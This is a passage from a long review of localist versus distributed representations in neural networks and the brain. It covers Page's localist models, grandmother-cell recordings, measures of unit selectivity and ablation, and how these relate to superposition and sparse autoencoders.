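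### What interventions show about constituents

Experiments like these bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, because they change something inside the model and observe the effect. On one common account of causation, a state is a cause if changing it would change the outcome. A component of a vector can pass this test. If a later unit has the weights *w*, its weighted sum is

$$w\cdot T=w\cdot(\text{John}\otimes a)+w\cdot(\text{Mary}\otimes p)$$

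Removing John as agent subtracts exactly the first term from the sum, even if no separate group of units contains that term. In this sense, a constituent can affect the sum without being a separate physical object.

This answers only part of the objection, because the vector can also be written as a sum of other products, and removing one of those would change the output too. John as agent is a real constituent of the network only if changing it has the same kind of effect in many sentences. If we replaced it with Bill as agent, the model should treat Bill as the one who loves, whatever else the sentence contained.

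The existing experiments don't provide this test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the last token's entire vector, which showed that the vector carries several kinds of binding information that affect the answer, but not that each kind has its own direction. Weakening the group of Texas neurons came closer to changing a single constituent, but it changed which state the model represented, not the role of one item among several.

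Fodor and McLaughlin could also argue that transformers support their side. A transformer's separate vectors keep the words in order, so part of its representation is concatenative. If it binds Ann to pie by going back to those vectors, it may be systematic because its design includes something like classical constituents. A fairer test of tensor products would use a single vector that represents several bindings, such as the one an image model produces for a duck on a capybara. Researchers would have to replace only the part of the vector that represents what is on top, then check, with animals they had not used to find that part, whether the model describes the new scene correctly.

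## Page's localist manifesto and the replies

Localists objected to distributed patterns as connectionists, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticized them from outside connectionism. By the late 1990s most connectionist models in psychology had no units for words, faces or other familiar things. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, Page (2000) argued that researchers had underestimated models with such units and often misunderstood what localists were proposing. The journal printed his article with replies from other researchers.

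### What makes a model localist

By Page's definition, a model is localist for words, for example, if every word it represents has at least one unit that responds most strongly to that word. The unit may also respond weakly to similar words, and a word may have several units, so losing one need not erase the word. The model's other layers can be distributed. Carpenter (1999), in *Combining distributed and localist computations in real-time neural networks*, pointed out that they normally will be, because adding another layer on top of one with dedicated units would be redundant. Page's opponents held that a model needs no dedicated units for the things it represents, a view he called "thoroughgoing" distributed representation.

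This definition is looser than the one from 1986, but it still limits how many items a layer can represent in a localist way. Each unit responds most strongly to only one item (leaving ties aside), so a layer of 100 units can be localist for at most 100 items. If the layer represents 1,000 features, it can't be localist for all of them. Superposition therefore rules out a localist code for all of a layer's features, but a network can have superposition in one layer and dedicated units in another. Elhage and colleagues mention a hypothesis of this kind about the brain, in which each area computes with a sparse code and compresses it to send to other areas along a limited number of nerve fibres.

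The definition also depends on which items count as familiar. Golden (2000), in *Some cautionary remarks on the "localist model" concept*, argued that familiarity is meaningful only relative to the model's task. For example, the three-unit animal code is localist in a task about birds and distributed in a task about owls.

### How the model recognizes and learns a pattern

*Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) works through a small example with 110 photographs of faces, showing about 16 people with seven expressions. Earlier researchers had reduced each photograph from 10,000 pixels to 50 numbers. The network has 50 input units for these numbers and a second layer of 110 units, one for each photograph. Each second-layer unit's 50 incoming weights are a copy of its photograph's numbers.

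When the network receives a face, each unit in the second layer gets an input $I_i$ equal to 2 minus the distance between the face and the unit's weights, plus a little noise. Its activity $a_i$ then changes according to

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=-0.2a_i-0.4J_i+I_i+\text{noise}$$

where $J_i$ is the activity of the strongest other unit. The first term makes activity leak away, and the second makes the units compete. The first unit to reach an activity of 1 identifies the face.

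Suppose only two units matter, there is no noise, and the face matches the first unit exactly but is at a distance of 0.5 from the second. Their inputs are 2 and 1.5. If both start from zero, the first reaches 1 at a time of about 0.57, when the second is at about 0.70. The first unit wins, but the second unit's activity still shows that the face resembles the one that unit has learned.

Page set these weights directly. In the learning procedure of his 2000 article, as Carpenter describes it, a spare unit learns a new pattern if the pattern's similarity to everything the network has already learned is below a threshold. For example, the learned pattern 11110000 and the new input 11101000 have a cosine similarity of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.9, a spare unit would learn the new pattern, but with a threshold of 0.7, the old unit would respond and no weights would change.

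Carpenter thought this procedure was useful but incomplete. Because a unit never changes after it has learned its pattern, it can't refine its representation of a category as more examples are presented. She noted that a fuller model could allow controlled changes, and that Page implied as much later in his article. Robert French and Elizabeth Thomas made a related objection in *Why localist connectionist models are inadequate for categorization* (2000). They argued that the internal representations of localist networks don't reflect how much the members of a category vary.

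### Overwriting old learning

The spare units protect old knowledge, which is probably the strongest practical argument for Page's model. A network that stores many associations in the same weights may lose them when it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic interference. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French describes a network that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained on the 17 sums that add 1 and a number from 1 to 9, in either order. The network forgot these sums abruptly when it learned others, whereas people who learn new partners for words they have already paired forget the old pairs fairly gradually.

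A single output unit with three weights shows why. With weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the input (1, 1, 0) gives the correct output, 1. A new input, (0, 1, 1), should give 0 but gives 0.5. A standard learning rule corrects this by subtracting 0.25 from each of the two weights that the new input uses. The weights are then (0.5, 0.25, −0.25), which give the correct output for the new input but only 0.75 for the old one. Weights of about (0.67, 0.33, −0.33) would give both correct outputs, and the network would approach them if training alternated between the two inputs. In Page's model, each input would have its own unit with its own weight to the output. Learning the second input would then not change the output for the first, but the model would need another unit for every new pattern.

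The overlap between the two inputs determines how much the network forgets, just as the overlap between two directions determines how much they interfere in superposition. But superposition causes interference even when the weights are fixed, while overwriting happens only with further learning. Developers usually train language models on shuffled text, which mixes old and new material, so catastrophic interference is less of a problem during that training. Page's argument from overwriting therefore doesn't show that such a model would benefit from dedicated units.

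In 1995 McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that the brain uses two learning systems to keep new learning from interfering with old. The hippocampus stores new associations quickly, and the cortex learns them slowly, mixed with old ones. Plaut and McClelland used this account against Page in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*. They argued that if the cortex could learn quickly without interference, as a localist theory implies, it would not need the hippocampus, and the division between the two systems would be unexplained.

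Page replied that slow learning is useful in any case, since it lets a network average over many happy faces to learn what they have in common. He also found a gap in the 1995 theory. To relearn an old association, the cortex needs the correct answer so that it can detect an error. The hippocampus can supply answers for new faces and names, but the old ones are stored only in the cortex, so it has no separate source to check its answers against.

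French had proposed recording the cortex's responses to random inputs beforehand and mixing them with the new material. In the example above, this would mean recording that (1, 1, 0) gives 1 before changing any weights. The method works well if the recorded inputs include the ones that matter, but Page doubted that random inputs would protect an arbitrary mapping such as faces to names. If he is right, this theory of how the brain learns needs another source of correct answers. The brain could still use distributed codes if it protects old mappings some other way.

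The evidence about slow learning has also changed. In *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, McClelland acknowledged findings that the cortex can quickly learn associations that fit existing knowledge. Page thought this made the original theory less convincing, and noted that some of McClelland's simulations had produced localist units.

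### Stipulated and discovered representations

Plaut and McClelland thought Page's contrast between localist and distributed models obscured a more basic one, between stipulating what the units stand for and letting the network discover a useful representation by learning a task. They preferred discovery because it limits what the modeller can do.

Their example was the finding that people process words they learned early in life more easily than words they learned later. Page had described a localist model that would show this effect, given three extra assumptions. Plaut and McClelland replied that without those assumptions, a localist model might well show no effect, so the localist approach could accommodate either result. In a network trained by backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting weights to reduce errors, the effect arises from the training itself, so its absence in people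 would count against the network.

They also argued that much of what Page liked about his model came from its input. The unit for one face may respond partly to another because the two faces already have similar input patterns. Page's learning procedure didn't explain where such patterns come from, whereas Hinton's family-tree network had learned similarities that were absent from its input.

Another objection was that a localist has to decide how different something must be before it gets a new unit. Plaut and McClelland asked whether a reader who comes across the misspelling "Antartica" needs a new unit for it, and whether a restaurant with its salad bar in an unusual place needs a new subcategory. A distributed network avoids this choice because it can represent both what the two spellings share and how they differ.

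In his reply, *Sticking to the manifesto* (2000), Page argued that localist models could implement theories based on stored examples, averaged prototypes or remembered sequences. This versatility doesn't answer the complaint that they are too flexible. Models that learn their own representations also rely on some chosen by the modeller. Page later pointed out that people who trained distributed models often gave them localist input codes and treated this as a convenience. Hinton's network, for example, had an input unit for each person.

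Plaut and McClelland argued that the appropriate kind of code depends on the task. Dense, overlapping patterns suit tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs, such as reading English words aloud, while codes closer to one unit per item suit tasks such as naming faces, where similar faces can have unrelated names. They said that standard learning procedures tend to produce the appropriate kind of code, but admitted that this wasn't particularly well documented. Page regarded the sparser codes as equivalent to localist ones. Plaut and McClelland disagreed, partly because sparse distributed codes can represent more items with the same number of units, and partly because they saw the two kinds of code as ends of a continuum.

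The change from localist to distributed coding may be abrupt. *A phase transition between localist and distributed representation* (2000) analysed a network that works much like Page's and found that it switched suddenly between the two as the range of its inhibitory connections changed gradually. The toy models of 2022 also switched fairly sharply between dedicated and shared dimensions, but because of the sparsity and importance of the features. This supports Plaut and McClelland's view that the same learning procedure can produce either kind of code. It doesn't confirm their explanation, because they emphasized whether similar inputs need similar outputs, which the toy models didn't vary.

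### Detection, counting and clarity

Some replies gave further reasons for dedicated units. In *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000), Horace Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin argued that localist codes make it easier to detect a feature in noisy data and to count how often it occurs. An animal needs such counts to learn whether two events tend to occur together.

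Suppose an observer sees 40 animals one at a time, encodes each with the three-unit code, and keeps only the total number of times each unit was on. If the bird unit was on 30 times, the water unit 20 times and the meat unit 25 times, there could have been anywhere from 0 to 20 penguins. With a dedicated penguin unit, the unit's total would be the number of penguins. A later unit could also detect each penguin from the distributed pattern and keep count, but that unit would be localist for penguins.

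Dedicated units are less useful for counting unforeseen events. In *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations*, Gardner-Medwin and Barlow (2001) found that distributed codes can count many unforeseen or rare events, though less efficiently than dedicated units. They also concluded that for the brain to count a rare but important event well, the event needs more active cells than a common or unimportant one. In the toy models of superposition, importance likewise made a feature more likely to get its own dimension, but rarity made it more likely to share one. The toy models were trained to reconstruct each input separately, not to count events, so they give no reason to expect a trained network to favour rare features by giving them more active units.

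Cook cared less about efficiency than about understanding the model. In *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), he argued that distributed representations usually can't be interpreted and so contribute little to psychology, while processing in a localist network can be transparent. Martindale (2000), in *Localist representations are a desirable emergent property of neurologically plausible neural networks*, also found distributed models hard to understand. His title suggests that a localist can value clarity and still expect localist units to emerge without being stipulated.

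### Exponential capacity in a localist layer

Page later used his face network to question a well-known argument for distributed codes in the brain. In 1996 Larry Abbott, Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovee analysed recordings from 14 neurons in monkeys looking at faces. They estimated that *N* neurons could distinguish about $3\times2^{0.4N}$ faces with 50% accuracy, and took this exponential growth as evidence of a distributed code.

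Page applied the same analysis to his network, leaving out the unit dedicated to whichever face was present. The number of distinguishable faces again grew exponentially with the number of units. Each unit added 0.23 to 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits for each monkey neuron. The units gave information about faces they didn't stand for because they responded more strongly to similar faces than to dissimilar ones.

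Extending Page's curve to 100 units gives at least 150 million distinguishable faces, although the network had learned only 110. Exponential growth therefore measures how many inputs someone could tell apart from the units' activity, not whether familiar items have their own units. Since localist and distributed codes can produce the same curve, it doesn't show that the monkeys' neurons were localist either.

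### A learned list outside the network

Page's face network is somewhat like the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. It compares a vector of 50 numbers with 110 learned patterns, so it too has more patterns than dimensions. The main difference is that Page's units compete to identify one face, while an autoencoder may need several latents at once. An autoencoder also takes its vectors from another network, which doesn't contain the list of latents.

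This list is partly chosen in advance and partly discovered. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time, and training then finds the directions. Page similarly decided that familiar items should have units, but a learning procedure could determine which patterns the units learned.

Plaut and McClelland's question about "Antartica" is also a problem for sparse autoencoders. Their latents are learned, but researchers still have to decide how finely to divide things up. The sparsity penalty and the number of latents affect whether punctuation gets one latent or several, much as Page's threshold affects whether a misspelling gets its own unit. Different training runs can also produce different sets of latents.

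But Plaut and McClelland were right that the units of a trained network need not match its meaningful features. Some runs of Hinton's family-tree network produced units with clear meanings, but Plaut and McClelland thought that the meaningful features more generally lay along principal components. These are directions at right angles to one another, chosen to capture as much of the variation in the activity as possible. A layer has at most as many principal components as dimensions, so their account allows too few directions for superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

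Work with sparse autoencoders only partly supports each side. The networks that researchers now study support the case for discovery, because training determined their codes and can produce either dedicated or shared units. The autoencoders support Cook's view that a list with one entry per feature is easier to understand. But Page wanted those entries to be units in the model itself, where their activity would affect what the model does next. A useful list outside the network shows that a localist description can help people understand a distributed code, but it doesn't show that the network has a localist code.

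One could connect the list to the network by replacing an activation vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The latents would then influence the network's answers, and the modified network might satisfy Page's definition for some features. Good performance would show that the latents preserve the information the network needs, but not that the original network divides the information in the same way.

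Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, proposes building the localist code into the language model instead, with an adjustable "locality dial" that makes its internal representations more localist or more distributed. Researchers could test Page's position more directly by comparing settings of the dial to see how much clearer dedicated units make the representations and how much they reduce performance.

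## Grandmother units and the measurement of selectivity

Page wanted dedicated units inside the network itself. Researchers can look for them by recording from one neuron or hidden unit at a time while presenting many different stimuli. If a unit responds only to pictures of one person, people tend to call it a grandmother unit, but this label combines three claims. The first is that the unit responds to only one thing. A weaker claim is that someone can interpret the unit as standing for one thing, as a smoke alarm stands for smoke even though steam sometimes sets it off. The third is that the system depends on the unit and could not represent that thing without it.

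A unit's selectivity does not determine whether the network depends on it. If three identical units respond only to owls, the network can lose any one of them without harm. A unit that responds only to owls but has no outgoing connections cannot affect the rest of the network. But a network that numbers its items in binary depends on every unit, although no unit stands for anything in particular.

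### What the recordings can show

In 1969 Charles Gross and his colleagues found a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex that responded selectively to images of hands. Gross later recalled being nervous about calling it a "hand cell". In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues reported neurons in the human hippocampus that responded to particular people, objects or scenes, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

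Jeffrey Bowers used such findings in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) to argue that localist models in psychology are compatible with what we know about the brain. He was mostly defending the second of the three claims. He cared about how many things a neuron codes for, not how many it responds to. For example, a unit for the word "blue" may respond weakly to "blur", because the words share three letters, but Bowers would still say that it codes for "blue".

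Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), replied that the recordings show much less than this. One of the studies used 27 faces to test 850 neurons in the temporal lobe of monkeys. A single neuron responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. Nobody knows how it would have responded to other faces, or whether it was responding to the whole face or to a feature that the other 26 lacked.

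A short calculation shows how little 27 faces can establish. If a neuron responds to a proportion *f* of all faces, the chance that it responds to exactly one of the 27 is

$$27f(1-f)^{26}$$

A neuron that responds to 1% of all faces, or ten in a thousand, has about a 21% chance of looking like a grandmother unit in an experiment. For a neuron that responds to 4% of faces, the chance is about 37%.

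Quian Quiroga's group estimated how many objects each neuron they recorded would respond to if they could test every object. By their estimate, a familiar object may activate about two in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. The region has about a billion neurons, so that makes about 2 million neurons per object, and each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 objects. Plaut and McClelland added that the hippocampus probably has sparser codes than other regions, so most neurons elsewhere would help represent hundreds of objects.

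Bowers had suggested that all the things a neuron responds to might be the same person. Plaut and McClelland showed that this is inconsistent with the analysis behind the estimate, which found that between 0.2% and 1% of distinct things activate a given neuron. If the neuron responds to just one thing out of *U*, this proportion is 1/*U*, and for it to be at least 0.2%, *U* can be at most 500, but people can recognize far more than 500 things.

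*Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) gave a better answer. Bowers and his colleagues had recorded from a model of reading that has a unit for each of about 30,000 words. When the model's settings let it identify words correctly, a typical word unit responded to about 50 words. The unit for DOG responded most strongly to DOG, but also to LOG, FOG and JOG. Fifty words is about 0.17% of 30,000, close to the lower end of the range for the human neurons. So a neuron that responds to 50 things could still be a localist unit by Bowers's definition.

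This shows that the count alone can't decide the question, but it doesn't show that the neurons resemble the DOG unit. Plaut and McClelland had proposed measuring sparsity, the fraction of neurons that a thing activates, separately from perplexity, the degree to which the things that activate a neuron are unrelated. The DOG unit has low perplexity, since the words that activate it look alike. In rats and mice, by contrast, a hippocampal neuron that responds to a place in one environment may respond to a completely different place in another, even if the environments are very similar. If a person's "Aniston neuron" responds just as strongly to a bridge and a telephone, it would be hard to call it an Aniston neuron. If its other responses are weak and mostly to similar-looking actresses, Bowers's interpretation is more plausible.

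Experiments rarely give such a clear answer. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* (2018) lists some of the reasons: researchers can test only a limited set of stimuli, neurons respond noisily, the threshold for a response is arbitrary, and categories have fuzzy boundaries.

### Activity and the knowledge behind it

Plaut and McClelland also thought Bowers had confused the question of which units become active when a word appears with the question of where the system stores its knowledge of that word. The 1986 definitions of local and distributed codes concern activity, but Plaut and McClelland thought Bowers's "codes for" made sense only as a claim about knowledge, which a network stores in its connections.

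McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading has units for the strokes of letters, for letters in each of four positions, and for whole words. The word "time" activates four letter units, each of which also serves other words, so the letter layer represents words in a distributed way. But if we remove the word unit for "time", the model still detects all four letters and no longer treats them as a word. The information that "time" is a word was stored in the connections between those letter units and the word unit.

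The activity in the word layer may still look distributed. Suppose every word unit counts the letters that match its word. The input "time" then produces an activation of 4 in the unit for "time", 3 in the units for "lime" and "tame", and 2 in the unit for "tale". Each input activates many units and many inputs activate each unit, even though the knowledge about each word is stored in one unit. Someone who recorded only the activity could easily mistake this for a distributed code.

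This strengthens Plaut and McClelland's criticism of the recordings, because a neuron's selective response doesn't show what the brain would lose without that neuron. It also helps Bowers a little, because if activity is a poor guide to where knowledge lies, broad responses are weak evidence against localist knowledge. Whether a neuron responds narrowly or broadly, researchers would have to change it or its connections to find out what knowledge depends on it.

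### Toast, tulips and grandmothers

Even a perfect recording technique would not settle what counts as "one thing". Plaut and McClelland first considered McClelland's grandmother, Ethyl Watts Shaffer, who seems clearly to be one thing. Their next example was a piece of toast that they imagined Bowers eating on the morning of February 28, 2009. He had never seen that piece before, so he could recognize it as toast only from his experience with other toast.

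A localist can have a single unit for toast in general, as the reading model has a single unit for all occurrences of "time". But toast raises the same difficulty as the misspelling "Antartica". Wherever the localist stops adding units, one unit will represent slices that differ in ways that sometimes matter, such as having jam or Marmite on them. The localist could instead give every slice ever eaten its own unit and let those units recognize the next slice together. Plaut and McClelland argued that the theory would then no longer be localist, because the knowledge used to recognize toast would lie in the connections of many units.

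Bowers replied that his theory requires units only for familiar classes of things. McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and activity in earlier stages of vision may supply the details of the tulip he sees.

I think this would be a good answer if the only worry were that the brain would run out of neurons. But it relies on patterns in earlier stages to do most of the distinguishing between tulips, so the resulting brain is localist at the top and distributed below. It also makes a testable prediction that a tulip grower should have units for varieties that look the same to everyone else. Without such evidence, the claim that people have units for whatever they can identify describes what people can do, but not how the brain does it.

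The restriction to familiar things affects what an experiment can test. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, a later blog post, Bowers discusses a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who recorded from face-selective neurons in monkeys. Each neuron responded along a single dimension of a 50-dimensional space of faces, and about 200 neurons together identified a face. Chang and Tsao took this to rule out cells for individual faces. Bowers objected that the monkeys didn't know the people in the pictures, and that no theory predicts a dedicated neuron for a stranger. He is right that the study didn't test his hypothesis, but it did show how a brain can distinguish faces without a unit for each, which makes such units less necessary.

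### A network that remembers several words

Recordings from the brain can't easily explain why it would develop selective neurons, so Bowers and his colleagues trained artificial networks and recorded from every hidden unit. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), they proposed that selective units help a system keep several things active at once without the superposition catastrophe, in which overlapping patterns can blend into one that no longer shows what went into it. The University of Bristol illustrated this with one unit each for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY. If all three units are on, the network is unambiguously holding those three names.

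They used a recurrent network, in which the hidden units also receive their own previous activity, so the network can hold earlier words while new ones arrive. It had to retain which words it had received, but not their order. The vocabulary had 30 words, according to *Superposition Catastrophe*, Mukherjee's reading notes on the study. When the network had to store several words at once, it learned units for single letters and single words. One of the 200 hidden units, for example, responded selectively to "cot". According to Medical Xpress (2014), the researchers explained that unselective patterns are good enough for one word at a time because each word can have its own pattern.

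The number of dedicated units grew with the number of words the network had to hold. Vankov and Bowers (2017) recall in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* that it also grew when the input patterns were denser and overlapped more. According to Mukherjee's notes, selective units didn't appear when the patterns could not be confused.

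In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues separated the effects of list length and vocabulary size. Each word had three letters, with ten possibilities for each position, giving 1,000 possible words. The network had 200 hidden units and learned 30 or 300 of the words, either one at a time or in lists of up to nine. This time it had to recall the lists in order. Bowers and colleagues then tested it on words it had never seen.

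| Training | Recall of new words | Selective units |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 81% | None |
| 300 words, one at a time | 100% | None |
| 30 words, in lists | Very poor | None |
| 300 words, in lists | Very good | 33 |

Lists alone weren't enough to produce selective units. Bowers and colleagues think the network with 30 words coped with ambiguous blends by guessing the most likely familiar words, which would explain why it failed on new words. There are about 594,000 ways to choose six words from 30, but about 960 billion ways to choose six from 300, so guessing is much harder with the larger vocabulary. The 2014 network did learn selective units with a small vocabulary, so vocabulary size can't be the only factor.

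The selective units in the follow-up stood for letters. One was active for nearly every word with a K and inactive for words without one. The code was localist for letters but distributed for words, like the letter layer of the reading model. Bowers and colleagues presented the result as evidence that localist codes can generalize. They can, but the network could recall a new word because it was a new combination of familiar letters, which is composition in Olah's sense. With 200 hidden units, the network couldn't have had a unit for each of the 300 words, and such units wouldn't have helped with new words.

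The limit on unit activity is probably part of the reason why training favoured giving the letters their own units and not just their own directions, but the experiments didn't test this. Suppose three items have the patterns (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). If the units can add, the three possible pairs give (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), which are all different. If no unit can go above 1, all three pairs give (1, 1, 1) and can't be told apart. The units in these networks had activities between 0 and 1, and large inputs barely changed them once they were near 1. A unit that serves only one letter avoids this problem.

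The toy models of 2022 gave a similar result: each hidden unit represented a single feature when features often occurred together, and many features when they rarely did. In both cases, sharing units works less well for things that are often present together. But the toy networks often had fewer hidden units than features, so dedicating units to some features meant leaving others out. The word network had 200 units for 30 letters, enough to give every letter several. Its dedicated units therefore show that sharing was harmful in that task, but not what the network would have done if units had been scarce.

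Later results make the explanation less certain. Vankov and Bowers trained simpler networks, with no memory for lists, to link random input patterns to random output patterns. They varied the density of the inputs, the number of hidden units and the number of patterns, and found no selective units in any of the 36 conditions. But when they trained a network on photographs of faces, with several pictures of each person leading to the same output, 16 of its 500 hidden units responded selectively to one person. The network saw only one picture at a time, so holding several things at once can't be the only reason for dedicated units. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Bowers's department, Martin (2021) found that more potential for the superposition catastrophe did not lead to more highly selective units.

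### Why measures of selectivity disagree

Whether a network has selective units also depends on how one measures them. Bowers and colleagues used a strict measure. For a unit that prefers words with K, they took its weakest response to any word with K and subtracted its strongest response to any word without one:

$$\text{gap}=\min_{x\in K}a(x)-\max_{x\notin K}a(x)$$

A gap of 1 means the unit is fully on for every K word and off for all others. Any gap above 0 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Units that switched off for one letter received negative scores. The 33 selective units in the table scored above 0.1 in magnitude, and only 14 reached 0.5.

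Other researchers look at a unit's average responses or its strongest ones. To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose we test two units on 1,000 pictures, 100 of which show butterflies.

The first unit, which we'll call patchy, has an activation of 1 for 20 of the butterflies and 0 for the other 80. Its activation is 0.5 for 45 of the 900 other pictures and 0 for the rest. The second unit, which we'll call faint, has an activation of 0.60 for every butterfly and 0.55 for every other picture.

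| Measure | Patchy unit | Faint unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the 20 strongest responses that are to butterflies | 100% | 100% |
| Difference between the average responses, divided by their sum | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Informedness: hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gap between the weakest butterfly and the strongest other picture | None | 0.05 |

Both units have perfect precision for butterflies. The patchy unit scores higher on the comparison of averages, because its average response is 0.2 to butterflies and only 0.025 to other pictures. The faint unit scores higher on informedness, because a threshold of 0.57 catches every butterfly and nothing else, while the best threshold for the patchy unit misses 80% of butterflies. The patchy unit fails the strict measure, and the faint unit scores too low on it to meet the usual criterion of 0.5.

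Precision is useful if a unit is strongly active and we want to know what is in the picture. If we want to know whether the unit could detect butterflies for the rest of the network, we also need to know how many butterflies it misses. Martin found that commonly used measures can't capture the full range of selectivity and tend to bunch units near the top or bottom of the scale, as precision does with both of the units above.

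In 2020, Ella Gale, Martin, Bowers and others compared several such measures on AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. Some researchers had described units in such networks as object detectors. Gale and her colleagues found that precision and the comparison of averages overstated how selective the units were. Even the most selective units missed many examples of their object, responded to many other things, or both. None was nearly as selective as the units in Bowers's word networks.

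The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. Naming a latent after the texts that activate it most strongly is much like measuring precision, so the latent for words beginning with S could easily seem correctly named even though it misses "short". To find the words it misses, someone has to test a list of words beginning with S and see which ones fail to activate it.

### Removing one unit at a time

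None of these measures shows whether a network uses a unit. Bowers and colleagues tested this by removing selective units from the network that had learned 300 words in lists. If a unit for K is necessary, the network should fail on words with K and do well on the others. They stressed that localist theories don't require any single unit to be necessary, because they allow several copies of each unit.

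On average, removing a letter unit caused failures on 25% of the words containing its letter, with almost no effect on other words. But a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage its removal caused. Among the 29 units that switched on for a letter, removing one of the 14 with selectivity scores of at least 0.5 caused failures on about 16% of the relevant words, compared with about 33% for the 15 less selective units.

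Two units for the letter "i" show how far selectivity and importance can differ. One had a selectivity score of 0.99, almost the maximum, but removing it had no effect. The other scored only 0.42, but without it the network failed on every word containing an "i". Bowers and colleagues suggested that the network still worked after the first removal because the second unit was still there. That may be true, but the first unit did not compensate when the second was removed. The later weights in this network therefore relied on the less selective unit, even though the other gave an observer a better indication of whether an "i" was present.

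Redundancy also doesn't explain every case. The network had only one selective unit for X, and removing it had no effect on words with an X. Information about X must have reached the output through units that weren't selective for it. But the network had developed its selective units while learning lists, and these tests used one word at a time. Removing the units might do more damage when the network has to hold several words.

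In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos, David Barrett, Neil Rabinowitz and Matthew Botvinick removed units from trained image classifiers and similarly found that a unit's selectivity for a class poorly predicted its importance. Martin later found that a unit's selectivity for a class was weakly linked to its importance for that class, but removing a unit rarely hurt performance most on the class for which it was most selective.

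Overall accuracy can hide the damage done by removing a unit. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes and a unit is essential for just one of them, removing it lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even though the network has lost a whole class. The loss is only noticeable when accuracy is measured separately for each class.

### Single neurons in newer models

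In 2021 Gabriel Goh and his colleagues described neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, that responded to one subject in very different forms. One neuron responded to pictures of Spider-Man, to photographs of spiders and to an image of the word "spider". This neuron resembles the Aniston neuron more closely than a detector for one kind of picture does, but it raises Plaut and McClelland's question about what counts as one thing. Someone could call it a Spider-Man neuron that also responds to spiders, or a neuron for anything to do with spiders. The second description fits more of its responses, but it doesn't name a particular person or object.

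The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama in 2026 provide evidence about what neurons influence as well as what they respond to. Changing the activity of certain single neurons could make the model name a state instead of its capital. This doesn't show that the model needs those neurons, because pushing a neuron to an unusual strength may have effects that its normal activity doesn't. It also doesn't show that they respond only when the model is about to name a capital.

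The weight-sparse transformers of 2025 allow a stronger test, because each neuron has only a few connections, which leaves fewer ways for other units to do the same job. But the readable neurons in their circuits show only that a language model can have such units when its designers make it hard for features to share neurons, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary models.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without its layer having superposition. A layer can also have superposition when some of its neurons pass every test of selectivity. For example, a layer of 100 units could dedicate 50 of them to one common feature each and use the other 50 to represent 1,000 rare features. A researcher would find only grandmother units in the first group and none in the second. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023) accepts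 that highly selective cells exist and asks what their existence implies. In this example, it would imply very little about how the network represents most of its features.

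## Whether distributed coding defeated localization or moved it

One could locate the word "owl" or a particular memory in a single unit, a whole module, a pattern of activity or a set of weights. People who argued for distributed codes usually ruled out some of these places and kept others.

### Local at a global scale

Hinton and colleagues saw no conflict between distributed codes and the evidence that different brain regions do different jobs. A system needs separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, because it must represent both at once. Two mental images, however, are alternative patterns in the same module. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

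Their example of chimpanzees and onions also depends on separate modules. If both concepts were patterns over the same units, the network would have trouble representing both at once. One group of units therefore represents whoever does the liking, and another represents what they like. The first group can represent any animal, so no unit is dedicated to chimpanzees, but the agent role is always assigned to that group.

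A memory is harder to locate because when a pattern isn't active, only the connection strengths persist. To store a new item without wiping out old ones, the network changes many weights very slightly. Suppose a pattern of 1s and −1s reaches a unit through 1,000 connections, and learning changes each weight by 0.001 in the direction that moves the unit's input toward the desired value. Together, these changes shift the input by 1 for that pattern. For an unrelated pattern, about half of the changes push the input one way and half the other, so they typically shift it by only about 0.03.

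It can even be unclear whether an item is a memory at all. Hinton and colleagues wrote that there is no sharp distinction between genuine recall and plausible reconstruction, since both produce patterns that are stable given the current weights. A Hopfield network, for example, can store a pattern *x* of 1s and −1s by setting the weight between units *i* and *j* to $x_ix_j$. Reversing every sign in the pattern gives the same weights, so the opposite pattern is equally stable, and nobody could tell from the weights which of the two was stored.

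Shared connections don't always prevent us from separating two memories, though. Suppose an output unit with two weights has to give 1 for the input (1, 1) and 3 for the input (1, −1). The weights (2, −1) do this, and we can write them as a sum:

$$(2,-1)=(0.5,\,0.5)+(1.5,\,-1.5)$$

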